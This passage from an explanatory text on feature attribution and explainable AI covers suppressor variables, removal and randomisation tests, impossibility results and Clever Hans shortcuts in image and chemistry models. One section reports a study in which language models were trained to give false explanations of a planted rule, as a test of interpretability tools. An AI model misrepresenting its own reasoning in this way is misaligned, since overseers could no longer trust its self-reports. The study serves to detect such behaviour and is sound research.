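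*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which a disease is equally common in men and women but raises a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, and the disease adds 3. A good model subtracts 11.5 from a woman's reading and 15.5 from a man's, so a reading of 15 gives a score of +3.5 for a woman and −0.5 for a man. Changing the recorded sex can reverse the diagnosis, so a ranking that puts sex high describes the model correctly. But a doctor who concluded from the ranking that sex affects the risk of disease would be wrong.

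Sex is a suppressor variable here, like the second sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. A ranking limited to inputs related to the disease would leave sex out, and a hospital that stopped recording sex for that reason would get worse diagnoses.

### What removal tests measure

Removal tests check a ranking against the model's predictions. Researchers usually draw two curves, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) defines for images. The deletion curve shows how the prediction changes as more of the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with a baseline, such as black. The insertion curve shows how it changes as more of the highest-ranked pixels are kept and the rest are replaced. A good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a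 single score, and describes such curves as common practice.

The main problem with deleting pixels is that it creates images unlike any in the training data. If a network's confidence that an image shows a dog falls after 30% of the pixels are blacked out, the cause may be the loss of the pixels that showed the dog or an unpredictable response to speckled images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to a comparison of methods to expose this flaw, and concluded that both effects contribute to the drop. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), existing tests often have difficulty distinguishing real attribution methods from randomly generated maps. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that can score better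 than leading methods on existing measures.

The baseline also affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence, so black is not always a neutral baseline.

Filling in deleted pixels from their surroundings makes the images look more natural, but the test can still mislead. When *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) did this, integrated gradients made the prediction fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a network. A steep early drop can therefore mean that a method has found pixels that easily disturb the network, which are not necessarily the ones that show the object.

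Another remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), also deletes the inputs from the training data and trains a new model on what remains. Blank inputs are then familiar from training, but the new model may rely on inputs that the old one ignored. If two inputs are copies of each other and the old model used only one, deleting that one does not lower accuracy after retraining, because the new model can use the other. ROAR would therefore count the deleted input as unimportant, although the old model depended on it.

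A removal test shows only whether replacing the top-ranked inputs with particular values changes this model's output more than replacing others. This is useful for comparing methods if the comparison includes a random ranking and several baselines, but it can't establish that an input is related to the target. In the earlier two-input example, removing the pure-noise input makes the classifier less accurate, so the input is important by this test.

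### Scrambling the network

One can also check whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks for image networks. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot reflect what the original network learned.

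The maps made from plain slopes changed when layers were randomized, as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, which are coarser and use the slopes at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero as it passes back through each ReLU unit, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that outlines objects.

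With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the randomized network's map for a real explanation. But the signs of the importance scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

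Two later papers objected to rejecting methods on these grounds. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that the handwritten digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Plain slopes passed too, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to choose between methods.

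Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found faults in the scoring. The check rewards low similarity between the two maps, so a useless method that produces pure random noise can get an excellent score. Scrambling from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. In a ResNet, whose layers have bypass connections, even the outputs before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated.

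Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation check but clearly beat slopes, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a removal test. This does not settle which methods are better, because several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP and the removal test has its own problems, but their case against the scoring does not depend on that result. Neither reply disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The check can still detect a method that ignores the model, but it is not useful for ranking the methods that pass.

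### What a credit reveals about the model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using an attribution method to infer how changing an input would change a model's output can be no better than guessing. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan and an attribution method gives their income a positive credit, a higher income would not necessarily raise their score.

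The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the credits add up to the output's difference from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the credit its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with a single input shows why they cause trouble. Let income be the only input, with a baseline of 0, and consider a person who earns 50,000:

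| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50,000 (the applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Any complete method must give income a credit of 1 in both models, because the score is 1 higher than at the baseline. But earning more would help the applicant in model A and hurt them in model B. The credit depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the case being explained.

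The theorem generalises this to any number of inputs, under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, for any two behaviours near the case, such as rising and falling, there is a model that behaves each way, and both models get the same credit. A rule that infers the behaviour from the credit is right about rising models with some probability p and about falling models with some probability q. In the worst case, p + q is at most 1, so the rule does no better than a coin toss.

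The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to slopes when they are used only for very small changes. Gaussian-kernel SVMs are not piecewise linear, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but they can have the same problem. In the earlier example with two support vectors, input 1 had a Shapley value of +0.47 at (1.5,0), although raising that input lowered the score.

This describes the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed each input by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the credits showed which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the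 five datasets of ordinary measurements, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference from a baseline, and they do this correctly. They are not meant to predict the effect of small changes, but people do read them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

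To find out how a model responds to a change, one can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming a limit on how steep the model is. By their formula, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting the effect of a single input. For ten inputs that may change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to reach a chance of just over 90%. Direct testing is therefore easy for one input but soon becomes impractical for combinations.

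### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers seldom know which inputs in real data are related to the target, so Wilming, Budding and colleagues created data for which they did know. Each case was an 8 × 8 pixel image. A signal that depended on the class affected the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and all the pixels had some correlated noise. A classifier could use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left, which made the upper right pixels suppressors.

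The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect. The researchers then scored each attribution method by how well it ranked the signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even with the strongest signal. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the activation pattern and related methods came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no signal, than to the lower left corner, which contained signal and no disturbance.

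In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues worked out by hand what many of the same methods do with two inputs, one of them pure noise. The results agree:

| Method | Credits suppressors in the images? | Credits the suppressor with two inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or slopes | yes | yes |
| Permutation importance | yes | yes |
| LIME | yes | yes |
| SHAP | yes | yes |
| LRP | yes | yes |
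| Integrated gradients | not tested | yes |
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | not tested | yes |
| Activation pattern | no | no |
| FIRM | no | no |

FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) calculates how much the model's average output varies with an input when the other inputs vary along with it, as they do in the data. Like the activation pattern, it uses the correlations between inputs, which are not available to methods that examine only the model. Shapley values assigned importance to the suppressor when they divided the prediction among the inputs, but not when they divided a measure of accuracy based on each input's own correlation with the target.

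The benchmark somewhat favours the winning methods, because it counts an input as correct if it is related to the class, which is what the activation pattern measures in linear data. Two of the winners, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, extend the activation pattern to networks and are supposed to explain single predictions. However, their maps for one image closely matched their average maps and hardly resembled the image itself. They had found the signal in the data but explained little about that particular prediction.

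### Does attribution need a definition of correctness?

Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures all arise because developers design an attribution method without first defining the problem it should solve. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which inputs LIME ought to highlight, so in effect importance is whatever the algorithm computes, and nobody can show that its answer is wrong.

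One proposed minimum requirement is the statistical association property. If a method gives an input importance, that input must be statistically related to the target. Its proponents consider this necessary for most of the purposes people have in mind, such as discovering causes of disease, finding treatments or checking a model against expert knowledge. A removal test cannot check the requirement, because a method can score well by giving importance to suppressors, which improve predictions without being statistically related to the target. Expert judgement cannot check it either, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that involves an unknown pattern or accept a wrong one that looks familiar.

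Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to models that people consider readable, including linear models, short decision trees and additive models, which sum one curve per input. A reader can misinterpret the suppressor's weight in the two-input problem as easily as a SHAP value. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate, but whoever investigates them must still know how the data arose.

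This argument is convincing as a warning about what readers infer, but less so as a general standard for attribution, because describing the model is also a legitimate goal. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to know all the inputs a model uses in order to discard the rest, and a method that left out suppressors would be wrong for that purpose.

Read literally, the statistical association property would also forbid giving credit to inputs that predict the target only in combination. In the simulated brain scans whose class was the product of regions A and C, neither region alone was related to the class, although together they determined it completely. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear data and that interactions need a clearer definition of importance. A definition based on groups of inputs would give both regions credit, but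 it would also give credit to suppressors again, because a suppressor and the input it corrects predict the target better together than either does alone.

So no single definition will suit everyone, but anyone who publishes a ranking can at least say whether it describes the model or the target, and choose a test to match.

### Planting a rule in a language model

To know in advance which inputs a model responds to, researchers can train it to follow a rule of their choice. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this in *Pando* (2026) with 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each copy learned to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's year, colour and horsepower. The correct answer came from a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields, and the researchers kept only copies that were over 95% accurate.

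They then asked another language model to guess the copy's rule from ten descriptions, the copy's answers to them, and the output of one interpretability tool. A third model applied the guess to 90 new descriptions. Some copies had learned to state their true rule, some to state a false rule with entirely different fields, and some had learned no explanation. These differences matter because a tool may seem to reveal something that one could have found out by asking the model.

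The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly. For copies without an explanation, the last column shows how well the fields in the guessed rule matched the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
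| Slopes | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

Asking the copy for an explanation worked best if it had learned to give true ones. Otherwise, only slopes and RelP, a method that builds on LRP, reliably helped, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. They helped more when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage was about 10 points for copies that had learned either no explanation or a false one.

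Zhong and colleagues also checked the tools' scores directly in one of the scenarios. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% for slopes, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The scores from several of those other tools mainly reflected which field was being scored. For example, these tools detected the model's representation of the car's colour whether or not colour affected the answer.

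For rules with four fields, RelP raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the guesser still had to work out the thresholds and how the fields combined. A simple program that used no information from inside the copies, but was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, got 77.1% right overall, almost the accuracy reached with slopes.

The results are good evidence that slopes and RelP can identify the inputs a language model uses. They are weaker evidence against circuit tracing, which Zhong and colleagues tested on one small model and through another model's reading of its output. The task was also unusually easy for attribution, since each input had a name and the rule used at most four inputs. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try 78 variants over about 25 hours, which improved accuracy over RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

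### Training the model again

A ranking that changes whenever someone retrains the model on the same data is a poor basis for conclusions about the data. An SVM's training problem is convex, meaning it has no false optima, so two runs with the same data and settings give the same scores. Slightly different data can still change an SVM's ranking, as it did for genes. A network's random starting weights can also change its ranking, and two equally accurate networks may use different inputs.

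In *Reproducibility of importance extraction methods in neural network based fMRI classification*, Gotsopoulos, Saarimäki and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network 1,000 times to see which inputs were repeatedly found important. Their main dataset contained brain scans of 21 people watching film clips that were frightening, disgusting, happy, sad or neutral. The inputs were 28,586 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. In each run, they tested the network on people whose scans had not been used to train it.

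They compared four measures: the raw weights, the weights times the inputs, the change in output when one voxel is removed, and LRP. For each measure, they repeated the training 1,000 times with shuffled labels to see how large a score could arise by chance. At their threshold of 1%, about 280 voxels would pass by chance in any run, so they highlighted only those that passed in more than 500 runs. In simulations with planted patterns, the raw weights produced too many false positives.

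The network had no hidden layer, so the study cannot show how much rankings vary between deep networks. Its training problem was convex too, but the random starting weights could still matter because there were far more voxels than training scans. Gradient descent changes a weight vector only by adding multiples of the training examples. With 2,000 examples and 28,586 dimensions, the weights keep their random starting values in at least 26,586 directions. An SVM's weight vector has no such random component because it is always a combination of training examples. A penalty on large weights would have shrunk the network's random component, but Gotsopoulos and colleagues used none.

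Some of the voxels most consistently ranked as important for sadness hardly differed between sadness and the other categories when tested alone. Gotsopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a sign of complex interactions between voxels. But a classifier without a hidden layer gives each voxel a fixed weight, and some of these voxels may instead be suppressors, which would be ranked as important just as consistently in another 1,000 runs.

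## What do the two models rely on when they are trained for the same task?

An SVM and a neural network can be about equally accurate on the same task and still rely on different inputs. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) found an example using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The task is to decide which of 20 kinds of object, such as boats, horses and chairs, appear in a photograph. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the same two models further. Both papers used LRP to map the pixels that counted for or against each prediction, for the SVM as well as the network.

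### Two ways to classify a photograph

Raw pixels make poor inputs for an SVM, because moving a boat slightly to the left changes thousands of them. The SVM instead received a summary of each photograph, which a program computes in three steps:

1. It converts the photograph to grey, limits its longer side to 480 pixels, and describes many small overlapping patches by the edges in them. Each description starts as 128 numbers, which the program compresses to 80.
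2. It compares the patches with 256 typical kinds of patch, which it has worked out from the training photographs. For each kind, it records how many patches resemble it, how far they differ from it on average, and how much they vary. This list of 256 × (1 + 80 + 80) = 41,216 numbers is called a Fisher vector.
3. It computes one Fisher vector for the whole photograph, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, and joins all eight into a list of about 330,000 numbers.

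A linear SVM for each class then scores these features, which are fixed in advance, as they are with a kernel.

Lapuschkin and colleagues extend LRP to the SVM by first splitting its score into a contribution from each number it takes as input, including an equal share of the offset. Each number combines information from many patches, so they divide its contribution among the patches by LRP's usual proportional rule. They then spread each patch's total evenly over its pixels, which makes the SVM's maps blurrier than the network's. In a removal test, adding noise starting with the regions LRP ranked highest lowered the SVM's score faster than adding it in random order.

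Lapuschkin and colleagues took the network from a public library and tuned it on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Its developers had already trained it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

### Wool, water and a copyright tag

The two models took the same test, on photographs from the 2007 collection. The measure was average precision, which is 100% if a model gives every photograph that contains the object a higher score than every photograph that does not. Averaged over the 20 classes, the SVM reached 59.99% and the network 72.12%. The results for three classes show how differently they worked:

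| Class | SVM: precision | Network: precision | SVM: main evidence | Network: main evidence | SVM: outside/inside ratio | Network: outside/inside ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | wool texture | outline of the sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | water | the boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | copyright tag, hurdles | horse and rider | 0.40 | 0.28 |

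The outside/inside ratio measures how much a model relies on an object's surroundings. The collection includes a box drawn around each object, and the ratio divides the average positive relevance of pixels outside the box by the average for pixels inside it. For boats, the SVM gave pixels outside the box slightly more positive relevance on average than pixels inside it.

The network was far more accurate than the SVM on sheep, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute to its use of the animal's outline. The SVM relied on the texture of the wool and, to a lesser extent, on the surroundings. Grass counted in favour of "sheep" and a human face counted against it.

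The SVM recognised boats by the water below them. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the "boat" class because they hid part of the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both models a photo of a shipwreck on land, the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence of a boat, while the SVM found strong evidence against a boat and classified the photo as "aeroplane".

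The models were almost equally accurate on horses, so the test scores gave no reason for suspicion. But in some photographs, nearly all of the SVM's evidence was in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. When the researchers erased the tag from one of these photographs, the SVM no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the SVM classified it as a horse.

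Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. The test score could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, just as the training and test posts in the LIME newsgroup example probably shared headers.

The outside/inside ratio would not have revealed the SVM's use of the tag either. The SVM's ratio for horses was 0.40, slightly below its average of 0.43 for all classes, and seven other classes had higher ratios. Most horse photographs have no tag, so an average over all of them hides the tag's effect in those that do. Researchers needed maps of individual photographs to find the tag, and the editing experiments to confirm that it mattered.

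The ratios are less one-sided than the three examples. The network's average ratio was 0.30, but aeroplanes, birds and boats account for three quarters of the difference between the models. In eight of the 20 classes, the network relied on the surroundings more than the SVM did. Its highest ratio was 0.68, for chairs, which often appear in cluttered rooms with sofas and tables. Chairs were also the only class on which the SVM was more accurate, by less than one percentage point.

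Small differences in the ratios mean little, because the two sets of maps were made with different LRP rules. The network's maps used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, and the choice of rule can change a ranking. The editing experiments avoid this problem because they measure the models' predictions directly.

### Was the type of model responsible?

In this comparison, the more accurate model usually relied on more sensible features of the input. The two models differed in much more than their type, so we can't conclude that networks in general rely on more sensible features than SVMs.

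The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes zebras, sorrel horses and many breeds of cat. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this gave it features that respond to the shapes of animals, so that tuning only had to regroup them into the new classes. The SVM learned only from the small 2007 collection, where one in five horse photographs has the tag. If the tag was rarer in the 2012 photographs, it would have helped the network less.

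The way the images were prepared also mattered. The SVM received separate numbers for each quarter of a photograph, so it could give a large weight to a pattern that always occurred in the same corner. Dividing images this way is known to improve accuracy, but Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that it also made the SVM more likely to rely on the tag and the water. The network received images of only 227 × 227 pixels, in which wool texture is harder to detect, and small print may be too.

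Training a network on the photographs that misled the SVM can help separate these causes. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, did this with VGG16, a larger image network, and the 2007 collection. To check that their explanations were stable, they computed LRP maps for many versions of the network, each with some units switched off at random. In the horse photograph they examined, the tag counted towards "horse" in at least 95% of the maps.

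So a network can also use the tag. Bykov and colleagues show only examples and do not report erasing the tag, so it is unclear how often their network used it. They also do not state whether the network started from weights trained on ImageNet.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to distinguish the PASCAL horse photographs from ImageNet photographs. Its maps highlighted the tag in some photographs and bars and fences in others, much like the SVM's maps. The horses did not get the highest scores, even though the network was designed so that its maps would show directly what determined its score.

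Training on a larger collection does not prevent such shortcuts, because large collections have their own accidental patterns. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), many of ImageNet's photographs of cartons have watermarks in Chinese characters, and a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet uses them to recognise cartons. Carton photographs also often have a date or web address in the bottom right corner, but networks are unlikely to use it because the usual image preprocessing crops it out.

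These cases suggest that the SVM's use of the tag had more to do with its training data and image preparation than with the type of model. A decisive test would be to train both types of model on the same photographs at the same resolution, then erase the tag from every photograph.

### Searching thousands of explanations

A person can't study the maps of every photograph in a large collection. For their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person need only look at a few from each:

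1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class and shrink it to 20 × 20 values.
2. Link each map to the few others that are most similar to it.
3. Look for groups with few links between them. The method does this by calculating the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, and nearly separate groups produce values close to zero.
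4. Show a person examples from each group.

SpRAy found four groups among the SVM's horse predictions. In one, the SVM relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding-competition equipment. The other two groups were photographs with the copyright tag, one upright and the other wide. Sorting the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels.

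SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network. The researchers had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the edge. Aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky, so their photographs got smooth blue strips at the top and bottom, and the network had learned to treat these strips as evidence of an aeroplane. Of the replacements the researchers tried for the padding, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most. Adding sky-blue strips to photographs without aeroplanes tended to raise the score.

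The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. The ratio had not revealed it either, because it was 0.09 for aeroplanes, the network's lowest for any class. The network mainly used the aeroplane itself, and its precision for the class was 88.08%, but it might still produce false alarms when a camera is pointed at an empty sky.

SpRAy's ability to find a shortcut depends on the shortcut producing similar maps in some photographs and not in others. SpRAy would probably have more trouble with a watermark that appears in a different place each time or in every photograph of a class.

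### Shortcuts in newer networks

Many recent networks first learn general features from large collections without class labels, and developers then build classifiers on those features. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in these features. They used a version of LRP that explains why a network represents two images as similar, by dividing the similarity among pairs of image regions.

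Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using features from PubMedCLIP, a network trained on a large collection of medical images. The classifier's overall accuracy, with both classes counted equally, was 88.6%. But the X-rays came from two sources, and only one included COVID-19 cases. The classifier was right about every X-ray from the source without cases. On the source with cases, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of lettering on the images.

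Kauffmann and colleagues found related problems in three networks for ordinary photographs. They measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs of trucks or fish, and again on photographs in which the shortcut no longer helped:

| Network | Task | Accuracy at first | Accuracy without the shortcut | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | every photograph got a logo |
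| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% | only photographs with people remained |
| BarlowTwins | 16 kinds of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% | only photographs with people remained |

CLIP learns by matching photographs with their captions, and words and faces in a photograph often help with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph. A person in the middle is enough for this, and the fish the person is holding adds little. For garbage trucks, CLIP used a logo, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins used the truck itself. All three are neural networks, so how a network learns can matter as much as whether the model is a network or an SVM.

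Models that compare whole images have similar weaknesses. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects, related to kernel machines, which measures how much a photograph of a product differs from photographs of faultless ones. Part of its score came from irrelevant fine detail in the background. When they shrank the images with a better method that smooths out such detail, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. PatchCore, a more advanced detector based on a neural network, also became less accurate.

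### The same comparison with chemical compounds

In drug research, SVMs and networks often learn from the same inputs, without earlier training on other data, so comparing them is fairer than it was with the photographs. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, trained both to predict whether a compound acts on a given protein. They used ten datasets, one per protein, each with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen compounds that they presumed inactive. The inputs were 2,048 yes-or-no values that record which small arrangements of atoms a compound contains.

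The network had one hidden layer of 256 units. One SVM used a Gaussian kernel and another used the Tanimoto kernel, which divides the number of features that two compounds share by the number that at least one has. All the models were very accurate, with a median Matthews correlation coefficient of about 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

Lamens and Bajorath then calculated Shapley values for the predictions in two ways. They used Kernel SHAP for all the models, and also a method specific to each type of model: an exact one for each SVM and an approximate one, DeepSHAP, for the network. The table gives the correlations between the values from Kernel SHAP, with all inputs included:

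| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM and Tanimoto SVM | 0.94 |
| Tanimoto SVM and network | 0.76 |
| Gaussian SVM and network | 0.74 |

By this measure, the SVMs and the network relied on similar but not identical inputs. Sampling error probably lowers all three correlations, but it does not seem to explain why the network differs more, since the two SVMs agreed closely under the same procedure. The correlations are between the values themselves, so they do not show how many of the top ten inputs the models shared.

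However, the correlations between models were generally low or absent with the methods specific to each model. Much of this difference may come from the methods, because Kernel SHAP and the exact method often gave different results even for the same SVM. Lamens and Bajorath suspect sampling errors. The exact methods' values are also on a logarithmic scale, which may add to the differences.

A chemist could draw different conclusions about the SVM depending on which method was used to explain it. According to the exact Shapley values, the Gaussian SVM recognised active compounds by the arrangements of atoms they contained, while the arrangements they lacked counted slightly against activity. Kernel SHAP indicated that both present and absent arrangements supported the SVM's correct predictions. For the network, both methods attributed more of the prediction to the arrangements that active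 compounds lacked than to those they contained.

Although the methods differed in the contribution they assigned to each input, they all ranked useful inputs at the top, and a small part of the inputs was enough. Lamens and Bajorath removed the lowest-ranked inputs step by step and retrained the models each time. With every ranking, accuracy held up until about 2,000 of the 2,048 inputs were gone, whereas it fell much sooner when they removed inputs at random. The 50 or so highest-ranked inputs still gave moderately good predictions. Because a model needs so few of the inputs, two accurate models can rely on different ones.

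## Why is a more flexible model harder to explain?

Two models can rely on the same inputs and still combine them differently, and a ranking of inputs does not show how. A linear score over d inputs has only d effects, one for each input. A model that also uses pairs can have d(d − 1)/2 more, because the effect of each input may depend on any other. With 20 inputs, the number of possible effects is:

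| Inputs that act together | Possible effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,140 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| any number | 1,048,575 |

A Gaussian kernel includes all of them, because it multiplies one factor per input. With two inputs, the product expands to

k₁k₂ = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1) + (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)

and the last term is an interaction. With 20 inputs, the same expansion has one term for each of the 1,048,575 groups. In a neural network, a single ReLU unit can make 20 inputs interact. If every input is 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19) equals 1 when all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

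### What one number per input leaves out

The models x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ both have Shapley values of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ at (1,1), measured from (0,0). But if x₁ falls to 0, the first model's prediction drops from 3 to 0 and the second's only from 3 to 1. A model with 20 inputs can give a different output for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of present and missing inputs, so any method that reduces these outputs to 20 weighted sums, one per input, must give the same values to many different models.

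*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes how Shapley values combine interactions between inputs with the effects of single inputs. Any function is a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs, including groups of one. An input's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of the term of every larger group it belongs to. The values therefore describe a model fully only if it has no interactions. In one example, a classifier predicted income from ten inputs, and people of the same age got different Shapley values for age because their other inputs differed. Giving every group its own number removed these differences, but ten inputs required 1,023 numbers.

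### When interactions improve predictions

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, compared kernel models with and without interactions. One model added up a separate curve for each input, and another used a Gaussian kernel over all the inputs. These are some of their average test errors:

| Data | Measure | One curve per input | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
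| Simulated robot arm | squared error | 0.598 | 0.317 |
| House prices | squared error | 0.161 | 0.092 |
| Strength of concrete | squared error | 0.149 | 0.157 |
| Diabetes | wrong answers | 22.4% | 23.7% |
| Heart disease | wrong answers | 16.8% | 20.6% |

The Gaussian kernel nearly halved the error for the robot arm but did worse on heart disease. Flexibility can reduce accuracy when the target doesn't need it, because a Gaussian kernel learns mainly from similar cases and so needs training examples for every relevant combination of inputs. An additive model can learn about each input separately and combine the results. Duvenaud and colleagues demonstrated this with a target that was the sum of two sine waves, one per input. They trained only on cases from an L-shaped strip, but a model that could learn additive structure still predicted a distant peak correctly.

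That model gives each order of interaction its own weight and learns the weights from the data. It attributed 99.5% of the variation for the robot arm to interactions among all eight inputs, and 71% of the variation for concrete to single inputs. These shares do not reliably show which interactions are needed to predict the target. For diabetes, the model attributed 96% of the variation to interactions among six inputs, yet the model with no interactions had a lower error. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) reports that a modified method did not need the high-order terms on any dataset it examined. A flexible model may therefore contain many interactions that it does not need for accuracy but that make it harder to explain.

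### Three questions about a decision

Even a short explanation can take a long time to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how long, for classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1. They considered three questions:

- **Smallest change:** how few inputs must change to flip the decision?
- **Smallest sufficient set:** how few inputs fix the decision, whatever values the others take?
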